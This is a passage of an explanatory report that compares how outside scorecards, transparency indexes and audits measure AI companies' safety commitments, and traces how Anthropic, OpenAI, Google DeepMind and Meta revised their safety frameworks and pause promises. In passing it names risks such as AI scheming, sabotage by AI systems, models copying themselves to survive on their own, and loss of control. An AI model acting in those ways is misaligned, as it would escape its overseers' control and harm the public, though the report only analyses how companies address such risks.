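A clearer change in conduct came in August 2025, when xAI published a new safety framework and its first model card. Later that month, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, counted xAI among four companies that said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Weeks earlier, xAI had been releasing models without testing for such capabilities. The change could raise xAI's risk assessment score on the new scorecard, but five extra points in that category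 add only 1.35 points to the overall score. Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful".

The other three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Until about May 2025, companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. After that, these four had to argue that their safeguards worked, both against people misusing the models and against extremists stealing the weights. This changed what the companies had to do, but it happened because their models had become more capable, and it is not clear that their promises had become any stricter. Stein-Perlman thought some companies' safeguards against misuse seemed adequate if they were switched on, but could not tell whether they always were. He found others opaque and dubious.

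### Numbers their author did not much like

Stein-Perlman said he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" on AI Lab Watch, and that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls. When he announced the rebuild, he said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. He replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any available substitute, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts, usually where companies differed most or scored unusually high or low.

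Another reader asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The percentages show how far a company had gone toward what Stein-Perlman thought it should do, and he did not say what score would make a company safe. Anthropic's score of 27%, for example, does not mean that it had removed about a quarter of the risk.

The ranking is somewhat more reliable than the scores. If all seven categories had equal weight, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, with every other company below 5%. But Google DeepMind beat Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, so it would rank first if those three carried most of the weight. OpenAI would rank second if most of the weight went to risk assessment, misuse and sharing information, where it beat Google DeepMind. Reweighting also cannot correct a mistaken score on a criterion, and nobody else scored the criteria independently.

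### AI Safety Claims

Stein-Perlman also built a companion site for specialists, AI Safety Claims Analysis. He used it to examine whether companies' own test results supported their claims about their models' safety. He introduced the site in 2025 in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, which gave a selection of the worst problems he had found, so its examples are not a fair sample of the companies' testing.

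Several of Stein-Perlman's criticisms concern elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of a set of AI research tasks and reported a score of 24%, against 21% for the previous model. But METR had earlier reached 51% with that previous model. Better elicitation apparently raised the score ten times as much as the new model did, which undermined Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because the infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation, though he had not investigated METR's scoring himself.

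Meta's tests had a more basic flaw in that they didn't let models reason step by step or use tools. Meta concluded from low scores on its own cybersecurity benchmark that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. When other researchers allowed step-by-step reasoning and tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Meta acknowledged the limitation in the next version of the benchmark but used the same method.

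OpenAI concluded that its o3 model did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, even though the model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattack capabilities, but did not say what the threshold was.

Stein-Perlman (2025) concluded in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies usually fail to explain why strong test results indicate safety. If a rating gives credit for testing, a company can therefore raise its score by publishing more tests each year without giving outsiders better reason to believe that its models are safe.

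### One judge instead of a panel

One person who reads model cards closely can more easily make such specific criticisms than panellists who each grade up to nine companies from a summary of the evidence. Readers can also learn a single judge's priorities and allow for them. But Stein-Perlman could change his mind, and in 2025 he changed nearly everything at once.

His priorities reflected a worry about existential catastrophe. A critic from the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047, thought the first scorecard focused too much on AI systems escaping human control. It gave twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight as for red-teaming, though red-teaming is easier to verify. It gave none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, both of which SaferAI later rewarded. The critic called the scorecard too "quirky" to put social pressure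 on companies. The new version keeps the same emphasis, giving scheming almost twice as much weight as misuse, and has no category for harms such as those to children.

Readers also thought the first security scores ranked the companies in the wrong order, because Google and Microsoft have far more experience protecting valuable systems than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Stein-Perlman shared this impression of Google but knew of no objective criterion based on public information that would capture it. A panel would also have lacked the information for such a criterion, but it could have let a security expert's general knowledge influence the grade, which would have made the grade harder to check.

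AI Lab Watch had no category for lobbying, which was another point of dispute. Stein-Perlman tracked lobbying on a separate page, which he summarised in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). He recorded, for instance, that Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. He left lobbying out of the scorecard because he thought a company affects the risk of catastrophe mainly through how well it prepares for dangerous models. Another commentator argued that safety frameworks have little force and that it matters more whether a company supports serious regulation and speaks openly about the danger. If both had graded companies on a panel, the grades would have reflected both views. AI Lab Watch reflects only Stein-Perlman's, which makes its scores easier to interpret but less likely to persuade anyone who holds the other view.

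The post on lobbying was among the last in the newsletter, which ended that September. By 2026 Stein-Perlman described his work as research on priorities for philanthropy and listed the site under "previously". In a second profile, he says he researches donation opportunities. He gives no reason for the change in either profile. The Future of Life Institute has used his tracker of companies' safety research, but nobody took over the scorecard, so it has no scores from after February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment.

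## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the counting of disclosures

AI Lab Watch depended on one analyst's view of what matters. The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to judgement because it only counts how many of 100 pieces of information a company has published. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. Most of that fall came from changes in which companies were scored. The leading frontier developers did lose points, but scores for risks and safeguards have changed differently from the totals.

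### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presents it as a way to see whether the industry becomes more or less transparent over time. The team planned from the start to adjust the indicators as the technology changed.

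The original list had 32 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the steps the developer takes to reduce those risks. The last 35 covered distribution and use. Every indicator is worth one point, so publishing the wages of data workers counts as much as publishing tests for malicious use.

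Two researchers score each company separately and resolve their differences by discussion. They agreed on about 85% of the scores in the first two editions and 89% in the third. Companies can contest a score before publication. The scorers' standards can still shift over time, but much less than those of the AI Safety Index's panellists can.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
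| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12, 54 | 33, 85 | 14, 95 |

Six companies appear in all three editions. The AI Safety Index also covers the first four in the next table.

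| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| *Average of the first four* | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| *Average of all six* | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

(One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

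Over the whole period, the six-company average rose by about seven points, entirely because of Amazon and AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that sells mainly to businesses. The average for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta fell by about six points. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 edition covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4, so it predates the 2026 changes to pause commitments.

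### Companies start reporting on themselves

For the first edition, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) searched for information companies had made public by 15 September 2023. For the second, they kept the indicators and scoring standards but asked companies to submit their own reports. Companies could include facts they had never published, which then became public with the report.

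Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that this new information added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44 instead of 58. Their comparison of the eight companies in both editions shows a rise of 19 points, so new companies don't explain the improvement. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon 29, but Google gained only 7, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1.

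AI21 Labs raised its score through reporting alone. The researchers scored the same model, Jurassic-2, both times, so the company could not have changed how it had built the model. But it published a model card and disclosed facts such as the carbon emissions from training. About half of its 75 points came from information that was new to the public. This was a real gain in openness, prompted by the index, but not a change in how the company develops AI.

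Some of the rise may also have come from better searching. In 2025, the researchers tested an AI agent by having it search for information on the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found more relevant information than the researchers had on 13 indicators per company, and less on 8. Not all of the extra information would have earned points, but it suggests that the manual search in 2023 also missed some public information, which would make the first scores slightly too low.

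### Harder questions in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the indicators much more. It kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 on subjects such as synthetic data, misuse incidents and whistleblower protection.

They also raised the standard for many points. Previously, a company could earn one of the capabilities points with any clear description of several capabilities. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Average scores for capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, even though twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models could do.

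Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information. The team does not estimate how all these changes together affected the average score.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2025 the researchers wrote the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. This can lower a company's score, since researchers cannot disclose facts that only the company knows.

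The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because the first group is more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a change log, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. That gap is much narrower, so writing a report probably does raise a company's score. Anthropic's five-point fall could easily come from the switch to a report drafted by the researchers, although its staff commented extensively on the draft.

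### What is left of the fall

The team announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The average had fallen by 17 points, but the companies in the index had also changed. The five that left had averaged about 63 points in 2024, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

Wan and colleagues compare the scores of each company that appears in both editions, and report that seven of the nine lost points. The averages below come from the published scores.

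| Companies compared | May 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta | 51.8 | 38.3 | −13.5 |

Comparing only the same companies removes nearly two-thirds of the headline fall, and also holding the reporting method constant removes almost all of it. But the seven-company average combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the other five lost points. Neither IBM nor Writer is usually counted as a frontier developer, so their gains are weak evidence about the four companies that matter most here. For those four, the fall is nearly as large as the headline figure, though OpenAI and Meta account for most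 of it.

A strict constant-item comparison could use only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues give examples of changes in what companies disclosed but no combined score for these nine. Nine indicators can move a score by at most nine points, so at least 20 of the 29 points that Meta lost, 28 of the 37 that Mistral lost, and 22 of the 31 that IBM gained must have come from indicators that the team had rewritten, dropped or added.

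The published tables do allow a comparison on one item that barely changed: whether anyone can download the weights of a company's flagship model. Among the nine companies, the number releasing these weights rose from two to three. AI21 Labs and IBM began releasing them, while Mistral's flagship changed from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. This accounts for part of the sharp drop in Mistral's score, since companies that keep their weights closed usually say less about how they built the model.

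Some companies clearly did disclose less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and didn't list the behaviours it had trained the model to avoid, which it had done for Llama 2. In 2024 it disclosed the type and number of chips it had used for training, but in 2025 only the type. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had earlier given as Microsoft Azure. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These examples are better evidence of reduced disclosure than the totals, but the team picked them to illustrate regressions, so they can't show how common regressions were.

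### Disclosures about risks, safeguards and outside testing

The first two editions used the same wording for their seven indicators on risks and five on mitigations. Among the eight companies in both editions, scores for risks rose by an average of 32 percentage points, more than total scores did. Anthropic gained four of the seven possible points, Google and Meta gained one each, and OpenAI gained none. Scores for mitigations hardly changed, with AI21 Labs gaining two points and the other seven companies gaining none.

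Companies also preferred the easier disclosures. Of the 14 companies rated in 2024, 12 described their models' risks, but only five published evaluations of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four evaluated intentional harms such as disinformation.

The 2025 edition has five indicators on risks and five on mitigations, with different wording. Seven more cover monitoring after release, including bug bounties, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. The table shows how many points selected companies earned in each group.

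| Company | Total score | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's total is less than half of Writer's, but OpenAI earned more of these 17 points. Most of the gap in their totals comes from training data, computing power and other upstream matters, where OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of 34 points. Google's total is very close to Anthropic's, but Google earned about half as many points on these safety indicators.

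Across all companies, disclosure about risks and mitigations seems to have stayed about level between 2024 and 2025, while the average total score fell. In 2025, four of 13 companies evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at launch, roughly the same share as had published harm evaluations in 2024. The average score for mitigations was 31% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, but the 2025 figure would also be 31% without a new indicator on protecting model weights from theft. The comparison is rough because both the indicators' wording and the set of companies changed. It may understate progress, since the companies new to the index scored close to zero on mitigations.

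Five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to assess risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not. The published counts imply that only IBM and Writer earned a separate point for naming the outsiders who tested their models before release. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk evaluations, and no company did so for its mitigations.

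The weight-theft indicator is one of the few that directly match a White House commitment. Eight of the 13 companies described their security measures. Wan and colleagues report that an earlier check of the White House promises found much less public evidence, and they attribute the difference partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. An outside rating can therefore prompt some of the disclosures it counts. This is useful to the public, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what companies would disclose unprompted.

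### When disclosure and practice move in different directions

A company can become safer while its score falls. In 2025, the researchers noted that several companies needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing their models. A company that builds such safeguards can earn three points by listing them, linking them to particular risks and reporting how well they work, but it can lose 20 points by refusing to discuss its training data.

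Companies have reasons other than neglect of safety to withhold information. Details of training data can help copyright holders sue them, and details of computing power can help competitors. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google said that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could expose trade secrets and help people find security weaknesses. Some secrecy may well improve security, though Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both managed to describe how they protect their model weights.

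The secrecy still does harm, despite these reasons. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in their models' final training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it for the most powerful systems. A year later, Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, still urged companies to publish this number, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for more openness. The figure would help people follow the pace of AI development, but it would not show whether a company had tested its model properly.

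A company can also lose a point just because its document has become shorter. The GPT-4 system card described how OpenAI's staff and automated classifiers caught misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned offenders. The o3 card includes much less about enforcement. This makes it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's work, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI stopped suspending accounts.

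Scores can also rise without any improvement in practice. OpenAI's one extra point in 2024 came from explaining that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. This implied that OpenAI could not detect text from GPT-4. The point was deserved under the index's rules, because OpenAI had disclosed something true and useful about a safeguard it lacked. Scores for data labour rose from 17% to 50% that year, largely because more companies said they used no outside workers.

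A company's score also depends partly on the effort it puts into the index. In 2025, companies' responses to their draft scores raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. IBM, which scored 95, closely followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team says did not affect the scores. The yes-or-no format and the published reports at least let outsiders check whether IBM earned each point.

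Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can game a transparency score, or use openness on easy subjects to deflect attention from harder ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, criticized the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) and later reviewed the indicators for the 2025 edition. Stricter wording of the indicators makes gaming harder, but it cannot ensure that a disclosure is useful to anyone.

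Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first identify who needs the information and for what decisions. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations.) Their main example is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which covers a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other developers can use such a report to look for similar threats. The report would be relevant to only a few indicators in the 2025 index, such as those on misuse incidents and enforcement, and a much less detailed report might earn the same points.

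## Checking companies against their own promises

Outsiders chose the criteria for all four of these series, so a company with a poor score can reply that it never agreed to meet them. It can't say that about its own promises. Researchers can measure compliance by looking for evidence that a company kept a promise. They can also compare successive versions of the promise, which is the most direct test of deepening. At the end of 2024, companies had published evidence for only about half of what they had promised the White House. Safety frameworks have since expanded to cover more risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause commitments.

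### Policies written for the 2023 summit

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues carried out the earliest check in the autumn of 2023, when they reviewed six companies' policies for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen researchers compared each policy with the British government's 42 recommended practices. They gave a policy 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet. Anthropic's policy received 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's 75% each, OpenAI's 74%, Amazon's 58% and Meta's 48%.

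For these scores, the reviewers compared companies' documents with a list written by the government, and did not check whether any company followed its policy. Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mostly because they had no published safety framework, and Microsoft referred to the one that OpenAI was still writing. All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that the recommendation was too vague. No company met the recommendation to let outsiders examine its training data.

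The results depended heavily on the standard used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, judged the same policies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It found some much better than others but concluded that "none are close to adequate". It also thought the government's list had left out independent risk assessments, so a company could have scored 100% without having any.

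### The White House promises

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues carried out a fuller audit in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

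The sixteen companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and they averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The worst result was for protecting model weights, which had three indicators. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and nobody earned all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because even if all five of the companies that scored anything had earned two points, the average would have been only

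5 × 66.7 / 16 = 20.8%.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Several of the eleven companies, such as Palantir and Salesforce, had few valuable model weights of their own to protect.

Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. All sixteen earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps that fitted a commitment even when the company was doing something else that contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point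 for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Why one audit cannot show change

An audit like this has a single cut-off date, so it has no earlier score to compare with. It also cannot separate what companies did because of the promise from what they were doing anyway. In one search, Wang and colleagues asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which was about half a year before the first companies signed. A company could therefore earn points for work it had finished before making any promise.

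The difference between early and late signatories suggests that this matters. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, though they had only two months less to act. Wang's team suspects that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified in treaties.

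In July 2024, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep the same promises, and six replied. The journalists found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information, which largely agrees with the later audit. The two checks can't show whether compliance rose between July and December, because the journalists relied on companies' brief answers and Wang's team relied on published documents.

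Someone could measure the change by applying the same 30 indicators to evidence from 2026. This would be fairly easy because Wang's team has released its scores, the reasons for them and its search scripts. But even a large rise in scores would only show better compliance with promises that have stayed the same since 2023.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories from A to F as the deadline passed. It reported in a press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

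METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses a simpler rule and lists whether each of the twenty eventual signatories has published a framework. Twelve have, and six have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight. Zhipu and Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged both to publish one.

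The Midas Project asked whether companies had met every part of the commitment, while METR asks only whether a document exists, so these counts don't show that the number of compliant companies doubled from six to twelve during 2025. The number of frameworks did grow that year, with companies announcing more than half of the twelve in 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

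A count of frameworks is also biased upward, because a company that has published one stays on the list no matter how much of the text it later removes. For example, Anthropic was on METR's list both before and after it gave up its pause commitment.

### How Anthropic fell short of its policy and then changed it

Auditing a company against its own framework is harder than checking that the framework exists. Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks so vaguely worded that it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was unusually specific, and in October 2024 the company reported four ways it had not followed the policy exactly, which are listed on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026).

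The company had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The policy defined a safe distance from a dangerous capability as a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area the tests were not designed to show that the model was still that far away.

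Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much riskier, which is plausible. But at the same time, it released a new version of the policy that changed the rules behind three of the four lapses. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, stopped specifying tests in advance, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. It said the three-month interval had forced its staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

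These changes may have been sensible, but they also made the policy easier to follow. An audit in 2025 could therefore have found better compliance even if Anthropic had tested its models exactly as before, and readers would have to compare the two versions of the policy to see why.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and logs the changes in each, so its framework has the best-documented history of any. The table is based mainly on the log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December 2026.

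| Version | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Testing every three months; stronger safeguards as an automatic response to a model that can copy itself and survive on its own |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
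| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models; public safety goals; sabotage by AI systems as a risk | Unilateral pause commitment; protection against theft by states; radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand outside review of a Risk Report; duty to disclose redactions | Access to unredacted reports for all regular staff (now at least 200 employees) |

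Anthropic added something in nearly every version, mostly procedures or disclosures. It usually loosened the rules for what it must do when a model becomes dangerous.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for GovAI, describes how the pause commitment weakened in stages. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached the next level of danger before the required safeguards were ready. A footnote allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Few readers seem to have noticed, and most went on treating the promise as binding.

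Version 3.0 has no general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
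- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. In that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

Both commitments depend on how Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research, so changing the definition can change when the strictest promises apply, even if their wording stays the same. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026 the company clarified that the second test is based on the actual rate of progress, so a model would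 not meet it if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down by as much.

### How deep the old and new commitments are

Anthropic's own account offers some evidence that the old policy changed what the company did. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet the policy's third safety level, which it activated in May 2025.

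The new policy commits Anthropic to maintain those protections whatever its competitors do. Maintaining them costs money and can annoy customers, so the promise is meaningful. But it requires much less change than the old promise did in 2023, when the protections did not exist. The next level of security, protecting model weights from most state-backed thieves, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

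In place of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so the target was not easy. However, Anthropic itself set the goal, compared the results and declared success, and it could have dropped the goal without breaking a promise.

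Outside review has a similar limitation. Anthropic will commission an annual check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It must also have outsiders review a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials. The Long-Term Benefit Trust later gained the power to demand one, which makes the commitment somewhat stronger.

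Williams and Freund were initially unhappy with version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They value the Risk Reports because models can be dangerous before release, and because no other company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, though it did weaken its commitment to build stronger ones later.

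### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other three companies have made fewer revisions. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version requires safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. It no longer tracks the risk that models would be unusually good at persuading people.

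In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The version of Meta's framework that METR examined in December 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

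The next table compares the frameworks as they stood in mid-2026. For these three companies, most of the entries on outside review and pausing come from the Future of Life Institute and its panel.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks added | AI research, sabotage by AI systems | AI self-improvement | Manipulation, misalignment | Loss of control |
| Risks dropped | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Persuasion | – | – |
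| Models in internal use | Risk Reports cover the most capable ones | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Newly covered | – |
| Outside review | Annual check of procedures; review of Risk Reports in limited cases | No outside enforcement of thresholds | No independent audit | No auditing mechanism |
| Pausing | Depends on competitors | OpenAI can adjust requirements in response to competitors | Earlier commitments in effect void | Weakened |

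All four companies have extended what they promise to look for beyond misuse by people to include some risk that comes from the AI system itself, such as sabotage or loss of control. Meta seems to have made this change within about half a year, since METR found no such risk in the company's framework in December 2025 and the institute credited Meta with loss-of-control provisions the following July.

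It is less clear who has the authority to stop a model. This matters because a promise to stop is unlikely to prevent a release if the people who want the release also decide whether the promise applies. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives.

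Simply counting commitments would not have shown most of the loosening. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in all four frameworks, including OpenAI's, which already let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta's promise had a similar weakness, which SaferAI had marked down, because it might lapse once a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

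The evidence of loosening is strongest for Anthropic, because anyone can read its old and new texts alongside the company's own list of changes. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the evidence is mainly the panel's judgement, and "weakened" and "void" are open to interpretation when the original promise was vague. For example, the sentence about pausing in Google DeepMind's first version also gave the company an alternative.

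### The companies' reasons and the moving goalposts

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

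Anthropic also gives more practical reasons. It had expected a model crossing a threshold to be a clear event that could persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and RAND had concluded that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security for model weights.

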